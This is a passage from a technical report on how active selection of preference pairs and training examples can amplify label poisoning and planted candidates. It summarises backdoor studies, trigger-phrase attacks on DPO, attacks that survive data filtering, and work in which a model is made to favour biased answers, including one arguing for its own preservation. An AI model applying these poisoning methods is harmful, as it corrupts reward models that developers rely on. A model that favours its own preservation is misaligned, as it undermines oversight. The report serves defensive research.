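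Image classifiers also recovered from poor starts. *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning* (Chandra, Desai and colleagues, 2020) compared five ways of choosing the first images to label on four datasets. One method began about 12 percentage points behind the others in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 18 points behind on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. By the end, all five reached similar accuracy on both datasets and on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the method that started worst finished ahead under six of the seven rules for choosing later images.

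The evidence on starting sets is thus mixed, and all of these experiments used the datasets' own labels for the starting set. Later labels can supply the information missing from an unrepresentative starting set, but they have to outweigh the wrong information that a false label adds.

### What a false label adds

An honest annotator's chance error can mislead uncertainty sampling in the same way as an attacker's false label, so a fair test has to compare the two. In the pool with two kinds of pair, an honest annotator chooses B on the first clear pair 2 per cent of the time, and uncertainty sampling then usually gets stuck with a wrong model. An annotator who reverses every honest answer chooses B on that pair 98 per cent of the time. The selection rule causes the model to get stuck, and the attacker makes this about 50 times as likely.

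A larger starting set reduces both risks. If it includes five clear pairs and annotators answer them honestly, they will probably all choose A. An attacker would then need to flip three of the five to reverse the model's preference. Active selection often keeps the starting set small to save labels, which makes the first few answers especially valuable to an attacker.

Experiments with wrong labels have so far not tested the effect of early false labels. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) trained classifiers on three tables of data (tumours, banknotes and telescope signals) while a simulation corrupted up to 30 per cent of the labels. Uncertainty sampling still did better than random sampling on average across each run. But every run began with 20 labels that the simulation never corrupted, and the later errors were placed at random, not by an attacker. The result suggests that uncertainty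 sampling can tolerate many random errors after a clean start, but it gives no estimate of the damage from a false label in the starting set.

There is even less evidence for preference learning. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) reports that no original research had yet addressed how to begin active preference learning without labels, and its own experiments use a simulated annotator that makes random mistakes. None of these researchers poisoned preference labels and tracked how the later queries changed. The claim that a false preference label redirects later queries is therefore an inference from the formulas and from classification experiments with honest or randomly wrong labels.

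Researchers could measure this redirection directly by running the same active loop twice from the same starting set, flipping one early label in the second run, and recording how many later queries differ and how far apart the final models are. They would also need to replay the first run's queries with the flipped label in place. The difference between the replayed model and the second run's model would be the damage caused by redirection, and the rest of the damage would come from the false label itself.

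### Rules that ask again

Other selection rules would avoid this problem. The next table shows the result of applying five rules to the pool with two kinds of pair, immediately after the false label.

| Rule | Score for tied pairs | Score for clear pairs | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling (smallest margin wins) | 0 | 1.63 | Tied |
| Leverage under V | 0.48 | 0.91 | Clear |
| D-optimal step with weights | 0.42 | 0.58 | Clear |
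| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, 95% confidence | 7.0 | 9.5 | Clear |
| Largest margin, as in the second stage of the two-stage rule | 0 | 1.63 | Clear |

Every rule except uncertainty sampling returns to a clear pair. An honest annotator will almost certainly choose A, which cancels the false label and resets the second weight to zero. Two of the rules return because the clear direction has only one label, the greedy rule because its confidence interval there is still wide, and the largest-margin rule because it selects confident predictions to check.

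Labels cannot redirect a query rule that depends only on features, such as leverage under V with a fixed encoder and a fixed pool. In the pool with two kinds of pair, this rule would divide 100 labels equally between them, and one flip among the 50 clear answers would lower A's share there from about 98 to 96 per cent. Nyarko's designs and random queries also choose pairs without using the labels, so false labels cannot redirect them either. A later section covers the drawbacks of random queries. None of these methods removes a false label's direct effect on the fit.

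The round-based method of Zhao and Jun uses labels to choose queries but limits how far a false one can spread. Each round after the warm-up fits its estimate to that round's answers alone, so a false answer affects the plan for the next round but is not in the data used to plan the round after that. A false answer can still make the method drop a pair while wrong about which response is preferred, and a dropped pair never returns to the list of unsettled ones. But every plan must also keep the uncertainty below a limit for the whole pool, including dropped pairs, so no direction goes without queries. The final fit leaves out the answers from these rounds, so false labels among them don't directly influence it.

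Hassan and Alikhani's method groups the unlabelled examples into clusters, measures the classifier's error in each cluster on a separate labelled development set, and assigns more queries to clusters with more errors. Regions where the classifier is confidently wrong therefore receive more queries. With a BERT language model as the classifier, this scored higher than choosing the most uncertain examples in 32 of 40 comparisons. The protection depends on the development labels being correct, so an attacker who can also falsify those could again keep queries away from these regions.

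Ignoring the margins can greatly increase the number of labels needed. Zhao and Jun consider a pool of d pairs in which each pair has its own feature and one pair has a small true margin ε. To settle every pair, a rule that uses only the width of the confidence intervals needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while their greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a margin of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. Developers who don't use past answers to select queries may therefore lose most of the saving in pools like this one, where a few close pairs need many more labels than the rest.

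## Planted candidates that steer which queries are selected

False labels change later queries only through the fitted model. An attacker who can add items to the unlabelled pool can influence queries before any labelling begins, by planting candidates that the selection rule scores highly. Most published attacks of this kind need no malicious annotator, because the harm comes from which items the rule selects, even though honest people label them correctly.

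### From a small share of the pool to a large share of the labels

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 pairs in a pool are planted, and the developers buy 100 answers per round. Random selection would pick about one planted pair every two rounds. If a selection rule instead picks 45 of the 50 in the first round, planted pairs are 0.5 per cent of the pool but account for 45 per cent of that round's labels.

More generally, let planted items be a fraction q of the pool, let the developers label a fraction b of the pool, and let the rule pick a fraction s of the planted items. The planted share of the labels is then

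q × s / b.

Under random selection, s equals b on average, so the share is q. A selection rule multiplies it by s/b, which cannot exceed 1/b. This limit is 100 when the developers label 1 per cent of the pool and 10 when they label 10 per cent. Active selection is most attractive when developers can label only a small part of a large pool, which is also when planted items can increase their share the most.

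Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, measured the effect on image classifiers. Their attacker had the model's full parameters and planted images that carried a faint pattern. All the planted images belonged to one class, so correct labels taught the model to associate the pattern with that class. This association is called a backdoor, because adding the pattern to another image can then make the model misclassify it. The learner labelled 1 per cent of the pool in each of ten rounds. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when planted images made up 0.5 per cent of the pool. The fourth column is calculated from the formula.

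| Selection rule | Planted images picked in round 1 | Picked after ten rounds | Planted share of all labels | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| Highest entropy | 89.4% | 89.4% | 4.5% | 43.7% |
| Smallest gap between the top two classes | 32.4% | 35.5% | 1.8% | 30.0% |
| Lowest top probability | 95.8% | 95.8% | 4.8% | 48.2% |

Under the entropy rule, planted images made up about 45 per cent of those labelled in the first round. The rule selected about ten times as many planted images as random selection did, but backdoor success was only 2.7 times as high. When the researchers forced every planted image into the first round, success was 46.0 per cent, so selection could have done little more harm than it did under the entropy rule.

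The second uncertainty rule looks safer than the other two, but it would lose this advantage in preference learning, where there are only two possible answers and all three rules rank pairs identically.

The attacker also has to fit the planted items to the selection rule. When Zhi and colleagues added the pattern without adjusting the images to raise their entropy, the entropy rule picked only 29.1 per cent of them in ten rounds. Mendez's master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (2025), compared planting images before selection with tampering after it. Tampering after selection worked more reliably, because the rule might not pick an image planted beforehand. On handwritten digits, one backdoor succeeded between about 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the round, when the attacker planted it before selection, and nearly every time when the attacker added it afterwards.

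### How much the attacker needs to know

Zhi and colleagues' attack depends on having the exact model. When they prepared the images using a model with a different architecture, or just different random starting weights, the selection rules picked planted images about as often as random selection did. Images that were uncertain for one model often weren't for another, even when the two models were similarly accurate.

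Two attacks from 2021 needed less access. In *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021), the attacker couldn't see the model's parameters but could send it images and read its predictions, up to about 520,000 times. In one version, the attacker saw the model's confidence in each class and knew the selection rule. In the other, the attacker saw only the predicted class. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the attack succeeded consistently with planted images making up less than 0.1 per cent of the training data. The backdoor worked more than 90 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall. When the attacker saw only the predicted class, the average success rate was 68 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on a dataset of house numbers.

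In June 2020, the same researchers tested their planted images on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that included active selection and human labelling, with their own model as the target. By default, the service sent an image to people if the gap between its two highest class probabilities was below 0.5. Every planted image met this condition, and 98.1 per cent received the label the attack required, while 99.1 per cent of clean images were labelled correctly. For a preference pair, the same threshold would select any predicted probability between 25 and 75 per cent, or a margin between about −1.1 and 1.1. Because a fixed threshold does not limit how many items are selected, planted items would increase both the labelling bill and the attacker's share of the data.

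The attacker in Müller and Böttinger (2021), *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, couldn't query the model and didn't know the selection rule. They knew only the public feature extractor, a large pretrained network whose outputs the learner fed into a small classifier. Müller and Böttinger planted 500 items in each of three pools, where they made up 1.3 to 12.6 per cent of the total. The learner started with 20 clean labels, queried 500 more by entropy sampling, and picked 83 to 100 per cent of the planted items. On STL10, a set of photographs, accuracy fell from 86 to 35 per cent for a one-layer classifier and from 84 to 70 per cent for a two-layer one.

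The attack worked by feature collision. Planted items from different classes had nearly identical features, so their honest labels contradicted each other. The classifier stayed uncertain about them however many labels it received, and entropy sampling therefore kept selecting more of them. In the worst runs the learner used its entire budget on planted items, so some of the lost accuracy must have come from having only 20 useful labels.

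Training the feature extractor along with the classifier removed the effect completely. However, this takes many labels, and a learner has few in its early rounds, when the planted items arrive.

More recent evidence comes from language models, although it concerns fine-tuning texts rather than preference labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, mixed 100 planted texts with 1,900 ordinary ones and kept the tenth of the data that an automatic scorer rated highest. At least 91 of the planted texts were among the 200 texts kept, making up about 45 per cent of them. The filter removed all 100 openly harmful texts in a comparison set.

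Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 2.55 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 after training on the poisoned mixture. When filtering removed 90 per cent of the mixture before training, the average rose to 3.30, whereas ordinary data filtered in the same way gave 1.65. For the other two models, filtering the poisoned mixture left harmfulness almost unchanged, at around 4.0 and 3.4.

The planted texts also survived filtering by two other quality scorers better than the comparison attacks' texts did. The uncertain images, by contrast, did not transfer between models. A plausible explanation is that different quality scorers favor similar writing, while each classifier has its own decision boundary. If so, keeping the scoring model secret should protect uncertainty sampling better than it protects a quality filter.

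### Which preference rules are most exposed

Different rules for choosing preference pairs favor different properties, so an attacker would need to plant different pairs for each rule. The table applies the formulas from the earlier section on selection rules and is not based on attack experiments.

| Rule | Planted pairs that score highly | What limits repeated picks |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Those the model calls a toss-up | Nothing, if honest answers split evenly |
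| Leverage under V | Those with unusual feature differences, even if the answer is obvious | Each pick lowers the leverage of similar pairs |
| D-optimal step with weights, or BALD | Those that are unusual and hard for the model to predict | Each label makes the model more certain about similar pairs |
| ActiveDPO | Those whose gradients point in a new direction | V changes after every pick |
| Two-stage rule | Prompts that the model could answer in many ways, followed by a pair with a large margin | The prompt's author does not write the responses |

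The four-pair pool shows how uncertainty sampling differs from leverage. Suppose an attacker adds many copies of pair 1, whose margin is zero, and honest annotators split evenly on it. The margin stays near zero, so uncertainty sampling can use the whole budget on the copies. This is the preference version of a feature collision. BALD would soon stop choosing the copies because annotators really are evenly split on them.

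Suppose the attacker instead adds many copies of a pair with feature difference (0, 2), and V has the same diagonal entries as before, 20 and 2. Each copy has a leverage of 2.0, compared with 0.7 for pair 4, so a rule based on leverage picks a copy first. Every pick adds 4 to the second entry of V. After four picks, the copies' leverage has fallen to 0.22 and pair 4's to 0.26, so the rule switches to another pair. The copies have a margin of 4 and a weighted D-optimal score of 0.035, below pair 3's 0.052, so the weighted D-optimal step would not have chosen any of them.

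Leverage rules therefore limit how much an attacker gains from copies, but they still favor novel pairs. With 4,096 features, an attacker could plant pairs that differ from each other and from the honest data, and the rule might pick many of them. ActiveDPO scales gradients, which at least prevents a pair from scoring highly just because its gradient is large.

When the encoder and the pool are fixed, leverage under V resists redirection by false labels. The trade-off is that an outsider can calculate in advance which pairs the rule will choose if the encoder is public and they can obtain the rest of the pool. In Das and colleagues' film-review experiment, the encoder was fine-tuned, so an outsider with only the public GPT-2 weights would have had at best an approximate copy of it.

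### Prompts, public data and the model's own answers

No published experiment appears to have planted candidates in the pool of an active preference-learning system and measured how its selection rule handled them. Researchers have tested new selection rules on other goals, such as reward-model accuracy and best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates several responses and a reward model picks one (Zhao and Jun tested both). The risk to preference data therefore has to be inferred from the classification attacks, though some of their conditions carry over to preference learning better than others.

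An image classifier's pool often consists of files that outsiders supplied, but the responses in a preference pool are usually the model's own samples. Outsiders have more influence over the prompts, which may come from users, and over any public datasets that the developers add. A planted prompt gives an attacker only indirect control, because the model writes both responses and training keeps changing what it writes. Annotators also read the text, so the faint patterns that attackers add to images have no exact equivalent. But a planted prompt need not look strange, because a selection rule can favour an ordinary question if the pool contains few others like it.

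Planting also doesn't by itself give malicious annotators more labels to flip. Suppose one annotator in twenty is malicious, the platform assigns pairs at random, and the selection rule picks 45 planted pairs in a round of 100. The malicious annotators will receive about five pairs in total, as they would without planting, and about two of those will be planted. Planting does change which pairs they mislabel, and those pairs may lie in a direction that no other label covers. If annotators could choose their own tasks, the malicious ones could label all 45 planted pairs.

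The model under training can itself produce unwanted candidates. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to give better answers when it mentioned the word "AI" and worse ones when it did not, mainly for prompts containing a common phrase. They sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best response with the worst. In 41.2 per cent of pairs only the preferred response contained the word, and in 0.1 per cent only the rejected one did. With human judges, the figures were 36.1 and 1.3 per cent.

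The labels were honest, because the answers containing the word "AI" were better. Preference labels don't record why an answer was preferred, so training reinforced the word along with the quality. The share of responses containing the word rose from 19 to 100 per cent after either reinforcement learning or DPO. Hahm and colleagues got similar results, with smaller increases, for nine other biases, such as promoting a brand or arguing for the model's own preservation. These tests used best-of-N sampling.

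The effect depended on the link between the bias and quality. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share of biased answers from 11 to 33 per cent when they were only slightly better than the others, but didn't raise it when they were about equally good. Using four outside reward models that did not favour the word did not prevent the increase, because these models correctly scored the better answers higher.

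Hahm and colleagues built the link on purpose, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. They did not use active selection, but one of their results suggests why it could matter. When they mixed the biased pairs into a normal preference dataset, the bias grew once those pairs made up 5 per cent of the data, but not at 3 per cent. By the formula above, biased pairs that make up 1 per cent of a pool would reach 5 per cent of the labelled data if developers labelled a tenth of the pool and the selection rule picked half of the biased pairs. Uncertainty sampling might pick these pairs early and stop once the model confidently predicted the winner, while a rule that seeks large margins could keep picking them.

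### Simple counters and their limits

The easiest defense is to limit the number of queries from any one source. If each account can supply at most 5 of the 100 queries in a round, an attacker with one account gets 5 planted pairs labelled instead of 45. An attacker with nine accounts can still get 45 labelled. How well the cap works therefore depends on how difficult it is to open more accounts. The cap is also hard to apply to a public dataset that combines many honest writers under one name.

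Developers can also compare each source's share of the labels with its share of the pool. A source that supplied 0.5 per cent of the pool and 45 per cent of a batch deserves a closer look. But a high ratio isn't proof of an attack, because an honest source of new kinds of prompt would also have one. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a similar problem with anomaly detectors, which may discard the unusual items that active learning is meant to find. They also tried training the model to resist small changes in its input, which lowered backdoor success on CIFAR-10 to between 15 and 23 per cent but did not stop the attack.

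Diversity constraints, which prevent a batch from containing many similar items, should work well against copies and feature collisions. ActiveDPO has such a constraint built in, whereas the practical version of APO could fill a whole batch with copies. Planted items that differ from each other would still get past a diversity constraint. Zhi and colleagues did not attack diversity-based rules, but they expect that such attacks may be possible.

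Provenance checks record where each item came from, so developers can exclude sources they don't trust. After an attack, the records also make it easier to find and remove the attacker's other items. However, developers may exclude prompts from anonymous users first, and those prompts show what people really ask. Provenance checks would not detect alignment tampering, because in that case the developers' own model wrote every response.

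Another option is to score the pool with a model that outsiders cannot query. This should stop an attacker who needs the exact weights, and limiting the number of queries would make the attack in Double-Cross harder. Keeping the model private is no defence if only a small classifier on top of a public encoder is private, the case that Müller and Böttinger exploited. Under DPO, a public service that returns the probabilities of a similar version of the model may also reveal part of the margin.

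Zhi and colleagues also suggest randomising the selection rule or combining several rules, so that an attacker cannot prepare items for one known rule. They did not test this. Miller and colleagues had proposed randomised selection in 2014 as a defence against points planted near a classifier's decision boundary. A later section covers how many extra labels random queries require.

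## Measuring how much active selection amplifies poisoning

Some of the effects described so far reduce a false label's influence under active selection, and others increase it. To measure the net effect, researchers have to poison both an active learner and one that selects queries at random, then compare how much performance each loses.

### The amplification factor

The amplification factor is the damage an attack does under active selection divided by the damage it does under random selection:

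A = (clean result − poisoned result, active) / (clean result − poisoned result, random).

The result can be any score where higher is better, such as the share of held-out pairs that the model orders correctly. The formula compares each rule's poisoned run with the same rule's honest run. A factor of 2 means that active selection doubles the damage.

Active selection can be the better choice even when the factor is above 1. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 to 84 per cent under active selection and from 86 to 82 per cent under random selection. The factor is 6/4 = 1.5, but the active learner is still more accurate after the attack.

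The amplification factor depends on what researchers hold equal. They can give both learners the same number of labels, or let each collect enough to reach the same accuracy with honest labels. They must also choose whether the attacker flips the same number or the same share of labels in both runs. These two attacker budgets are equivalent when the learners have the same number of labels, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about amplification when the learners are matched on accuracy with honest labels.

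Suppose damage grows in proportion to the flip share, which is roughly true for small shares, and one percentage point of flips does ρ times as much damage under active selection as under random selection. At equal flip shares, the factor is ρ. At equal flip counts, the attacker's share of the active dataset is larger by the ratio of the two dataset sizes, so the factor is

ρ × (random labels / active labels).

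The next table uses the label counts from the robot simulation, 958 for random selection and 413 for the better active rule. The losses are invented, and ρ is 0.7.

| Attacker's budget | Loss under random selection | Loss under active selection | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of labels | 10 points (48 flips) | 7 points (21 flips) | 0.7 |
| 20 labels | 4.2 points (2.1% of labels) | 6.8 points (4.8% of labels) | 1.6 |

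Active selection reduces the damage in one row and increases it in the other, although the learners and the attack are the same. With these label counts, the two rows give opposite results whenever ρ is between 0.43 and 1. In the earlier equal-information calculation, ρ equaled the ratio of active to random labels, so the factor at equal flip counts was 1.

An attacker's budget can also be defined as a share of the pool. If a group of annotators always answers falsely about one topic, the selection rule determines how many of those false answers enter the training data. Two learners with the same number of labels can therefore train on different numbers of false ones.

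### Exposure and location

Uy's experiment on tumours, banknotes and telescope signals is the closest direct test, although it concerns classification and has no attacker. A selection rule could do badly because a larger fraction of the labels it acquires are false (higher exposure) or because the false labels lie where they do more harm, and the experiment separates these two causes.

Each run started with 20 clean labels and added 100 more in batches of five, selected either at random or by smallest margin. After each batch, Uy trained a logistic regression on all the labels so far. Uy repeated this with 100 random seeds per dataset, using the same data split and starting labels for both selection rules. The score was balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), averaged over the learning curve.

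In one condition, every label outside the starting set had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, the chance rose with the example's difficulty, measured by its closeness to the decision boundary of a separate reference model. The average error rate across the pool was about the same in both. For example, if the average rate is 10 per cent and the average difficulty is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Uy's formula gives the hardest examples a 42 per cent chance of a wrong label and the easiest 2 per cent. If uncertainty sampling picks examples with an average difficulty of 0.6, about 26 per cent of its labels are wrong, compared with 10 per cent for random sampling.

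To isolate the effect of where errors fall, Uy also ran uncertainty sampling with evenly spread errors, at a rate equal to the average error rate it had encountered when errors depended on difficulty.

| Dataset | Advantage of uncertainty sampling with clean labels | Change in that advantage when errors favoured hard examples instead of being evenly spread | Effect of location at matched exposure |
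|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 1.45 points | No reliable change | No reliable effect |
| Tumours | 1.77 points | 0.84 to 1.26 points smaller at error rates from 2.5 to 20% | No reliable extra harm |
| Telescope signals | 1.09 points | No reliable change | Less harm from errors on hard examples, by 1.4 points at a 10% error rate and 1.9 points at 15% |

The extra damage that noise does to uncertainty sampling, compared with random sampling, equals the drop in uncertainty sampling's advantage. Uncertainty sampling kept its average advantage throughout, so the extra damage never exceeded its advantage without noise. On the tumour data, the extra damage was at most 1.77 points. At the end of the tumour runs with the most difficulty-dependent noise, uncertainty sampling was 0.24 points behind random sampling, but the confidence interval (−1.33 to 0.91) included zero.

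The results count against the claim that errors near the decision boundary always do more harm than errors elsewhere. They don't rule out an effect of location, because Uy matched the exposure only on average and only at the final budget. In the formula for a single flip, the shift in the gradient does not depend on the margin, which may explain the results.

Uy's results are better evidence about honest mistakes than about sabotage, because a malicious annotator could do more damage than either kind of noise. No example had more than a 45 per cent chance of a wrong label, but an attacker can reverse the answer every time. The errors were also on hard examples, while many attackers would do more damage by mislabelling clear ones.

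*Adversarial Learning* (2017) compared selection rules under a real attack on a classifier, in which the attacker planted examples near the decision boundary and the labels were correct. It found random selection "robust to the attack" but ultimately less accurate than strategies that mixed two rules. Under strict uncertainty sampling, the planted examples reduced accuracy for the first 15 queries.

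### How much the choice of flips matters

The harm done by attacks on fixed preference datasets depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips. If well-chosen flips do much more harm than random ones, an active selection rule that happens to collect the pairs a careful attacker would choose could make even random flips more harmful.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tested this with DPO on 42,537 harmlessness comparisons. They first trained a model on the clean labels, then flipped the pairs with the largest margins in favour of the honest answer. In their main experiment, they also added a trigger phrase to the prompts of the flipped pairs, to teach the model to give harmful answers whenever the phrase appeared. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers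 to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. The reward gap is the difference between a clean reward model's scores for answers with and without the trigger. Higher numbers mean a stronger attack in every column.

| Share of labels flipped | GPT-4 rating, random flips | GPT-4 rating, chosen flips | Reward gap, random flips | Reward gap, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
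| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

By GPT-4's ratings, an attacker who chose which labels to flip did as much harm with 0.5 per cent of them, or about 212, as random flipping did with 4 per cent. The advantage seems somewhat smaller when measured by the reward gap. The ratings are noisy, since flipping 5 per cent of labels at random scored lower for harm than flipping 4 per cent.

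Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast their 0.5 per cent with the 4 per cent or more that a different research group needed to attack pipelines using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Random flips under DPO also needed about 4 to 5 per cent, so the gap mostly reflects which labels were flipped. In the PPO work, flipping the pairs with the largest reward differences did not help.

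Without a trigger, the attack was much weaker. Flipping a chosen 25 per cent of labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50 per cent, so choosing which labels to flip halved the number of flips needed, whereas with a trigger it cut the number to an eighth. The result without a trigger is the relevant one for an annotator who can't edit prompts. An attacker who can also add prompts to the pool could supply the trigger.

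The linear model suggests why clear pairs suit this attack. When the honest answer agrees with the model, a flip shifts the gradient along θ by |m|/‖θ‖, which in the four-pair pool is 1.8 for pair 4 and zero for pair 1. Flips on clear pairs therefore all push θ backwards and add up, while flips on close pairs push it sideways and may cancel out. A few backward pushes only shorten θ and leave the orderings unchanged. Reversing the model's general preference for harmless answers takes enough backward pushes to outweigh the honest labels, which may be why the attack without a trigger needed 25 per cent. A trigger gives the attacker a direction about which the honest labels provide almost no evidence.

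If this explanation is right, uncertainty sampling should weaken the attack because it rarely asks about pairs with large margins. The two-stage rule of Muldrew and colleagues ends by choosing the pairs with the largest margins, so it could collect the pairs this attacker wants. The two sets of pairs would not match perfectly, because the rule uses a partly trained model and the attacker used one trained on all the clean labels. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, the most influential pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for two other models.

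Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied an attacker who wants to promote or demote one response. They compared a gradient-based method, which estimates how flipping each label would change the target's score, with a simpler method that flips the labels of pairs whose responses most resemble the target. The gradient method was usually better for simulated robots with few input features. The simpler method was better for product reviews scored by a neural network and was the only one that could handle a language model with 7 billion parameters.

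On a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs, flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels (about 90) made the reward model score a target response above all the others, while accuracy on test pairs hardly changed. Wu and colleagues attribute this to repetition in the dataset, which contains many identical or similar responses to a limited set of prompts. After reinforcement learning on a reward model trained with 1 per cent of labels flipped, the language model chose the target response 93 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. The researchers ran the language-model experiment only once. In two of the three robot simulations, flipping 10 per cent of the labels raised the success rate to only just over 50 per cent.

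A selection rule that avoids near-duplicates would leave this attacker fewer suitable labels to flip. It would also leave fewer honest labels near the target to contradict the false ones, so the amplification factor could rise or fall.

Kusaka and colleagues start from an existing attack and look for one that has the same effect with fewer flipped labels. With fixed features, flips affect the fitted model only through the sum of their gradient shifts, so any two sets of flips with the same sum produce the same model. Linear programming finds a smaller set, although rounding the solution to whole labels can weaken the attack. Starting from RankPoison with 5 per cent of labels flipped, the method reduced the number of flips by 8 to 13 per cent on a dataset of 73,907 pairs and by 20 to 30 per cent on one of 160,800. On the larger dataset, the reduced attack lengthened the models' answers less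 than the original did.

The method saved nothing on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the models had more features than there were training labels. In tests with synthetic data, savings appeared once there were about five labels per feature. A model with 4,096 features would need around 20,000 labels to reach that point, far more than many active learners collect. An attacker therefore wouldn't get this saving on a small dataset, regardless of how the pairs were selected.

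### A protocol for preference learning

No published experiment appears to have poisoned both an active preference learner and one that selects queries at random, with matched budgets. Studies of reinforcement learning from preferences come close, since they use simulated annotators and sometimes several selection rules. *B-Pref* (2021) found that uncertainty sampling beat uniform sampling, even though annotators reported more ties on the pairs that uncertainty sampling chose. *LEMUR* (2026) found a modest gain from entropy-based selection. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes annotators who mislabel 10 per cent of queries, but it uses active selection in every experiment.

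A direct test could start with a pool of responses whose true scores come from a fixed reference reward model. Simulated honest annotators would answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the scores scaled so that the annotators disagree about as often as people do. *RIME* (2024) lists simpler scripted annotators, including one who is always right and one who errs at a fixed rate. The first would distort the test, because every malicious answer on a close pair would either match the truth or flip a label that was otherwise certain. The second is a useful control for measuring how much of the damage any false labels would do.

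The test also needs attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

| Simulated attacker | Information available | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Flips assigned labels at random |
| Contrarian | The pair | Reverses their own opinion |
| Leaning | The pair | Favours one attribute, such as length, on pairs that seem close |
| Strong | The honest answer, the current model and all past queries | Flips the labels expected to do most harm |

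*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) provides a suitable formal model of the strong attacker. Like the bandit adversary described earlier, its attacker sees each honest answer before deciding whether to flip it. Unlike an attacker who sees a finished dataset, this one must choose which answers to flip without knowing which queries will follow. Running each attack once with all the flips in the first round and once with them spread evenly across rounds would show whether early flips do extra damage by redirecting queries.

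Every attack would then run under four matched comparisons.

| Labels collected | Attacker's budget | Situation it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | Same flips, so also the same share | Developers spend the same money under either rule |
| Enough for equal clean accuracy | Same flip count | One account with a capped number of tasks |
| Enough for equal clean accuracy | Same flip share | A fixed fraction of the workforce is malicious |
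| Equal numbers | Same share of the pool, fixed before selection | Annotators who always lie about certain pairs |

The last comparison is the only one in which the rule can change the exposure while the number of labels stays the same. For that comparison, researchers should repeat Uy's control, which gives the active rule the same fraction of false labels in random positions. For the comparisons at equal clean accuracy, they should run pilots with honest labels to find how many labels each rule needs, then use new seeds for the attacks. They should also test several accuracy levels, because the benefit of active selection changes with the number of labels. On clean tumour data, Uy found that uncertainty sampling's lead peaked at 2.5 points with 35 labels and fell to 0.3 points with 400.

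Ordinary accuracy alone is not enough to measure the damage. Wu and colleagues' targeted attack left it nearly unchanged. Accuracy can also mislead when comparing selection rules. On the clean telescope data with 120 labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered average precision, which measures how well the model ranks true signals above background, by 2.2 points. Similarly, a reward model could order most pairs correctly and still rank a bad response at the top, where best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning would find it.

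The protocol should measure the share of held-out pairs that the model orders wrongly, weighted by the difference in true score, and the average true reward of the trained system's responses. When the attacker has a target, the protocol should also measure how often the target wins.

The amplification factor is a ratio of two differences, so estimating it requires many repeated runs. In each run, both rules should start from the same labels and receive the same honest answer whenever they query the same pair. If the damage varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average damage is about ±3.7 points with five seeds and ±0.6 points with 100.

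Even 100 seeds may not determine the amplification factor precisely. If the estimated damage is 3 points under active selection and 1 point under random selection, each with an error of ±0.6 points, the factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 9. Researchers should report both damage estimates alongside the factor. If the interval for random selection includes zero, the difference between the estimates is more informative than their ratio.

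## What learning theory guarantees when some answers are false

No experiment has yet measured how much active selection amplifies the effect of malicious preference labels, so the most general evidence comes from theorems, which cover every attack that fits their assumptions, including untried ones. Most of the relevant theorems concern classification with false labels, and some of their assumptions fit preference labels much better than others.

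### Comparisons as linear classification

Suppose a response's score is a linear function of its features, with weights θ, and honest annotators always choose the response with the higher score. The honest answer about a pair is then the sign of θ·x, where x is the difference between the two responses' features. Learning the preferences is therefore the same task as learning a linear separator, which classifies each x by its side of a flat boundary. Theorems about linear separators apply, with feature differences as the examples and the share of pairs ordered wrongly as the error rate.

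Honest annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model sometimes choose the lower-scoring response, so some labels contradict the separator even without an attacker. These labels are most common on the close pairs that uncertainty sampling selects.

### Who chooses the false answers

Theorists describe false labels with noise models, which differ in who decides what is false and when.

| Noise model | Who decides which answers are false | Limit |
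|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Chance, with the same probability on every pair | The probability is below one half |
| Bounded noise | Chance, with a probability that varies by pair | At most η on every pair, with η below one half |
| Tsybakov noise | Chance, with a probability that varies by pair | The probability may approach one half, but only on a few pairs |
| Adversarial label noise | An adversary, before the learner sees any pairs | At most a share η of all pairs |
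| Malicious noise | An adversary who also writes some of the pairs and can react to the learner | Each new pair comes from the adversary with probability η |
| Oblivious corruption | An adversary who plans every distortion before learning starts | A total budget C |
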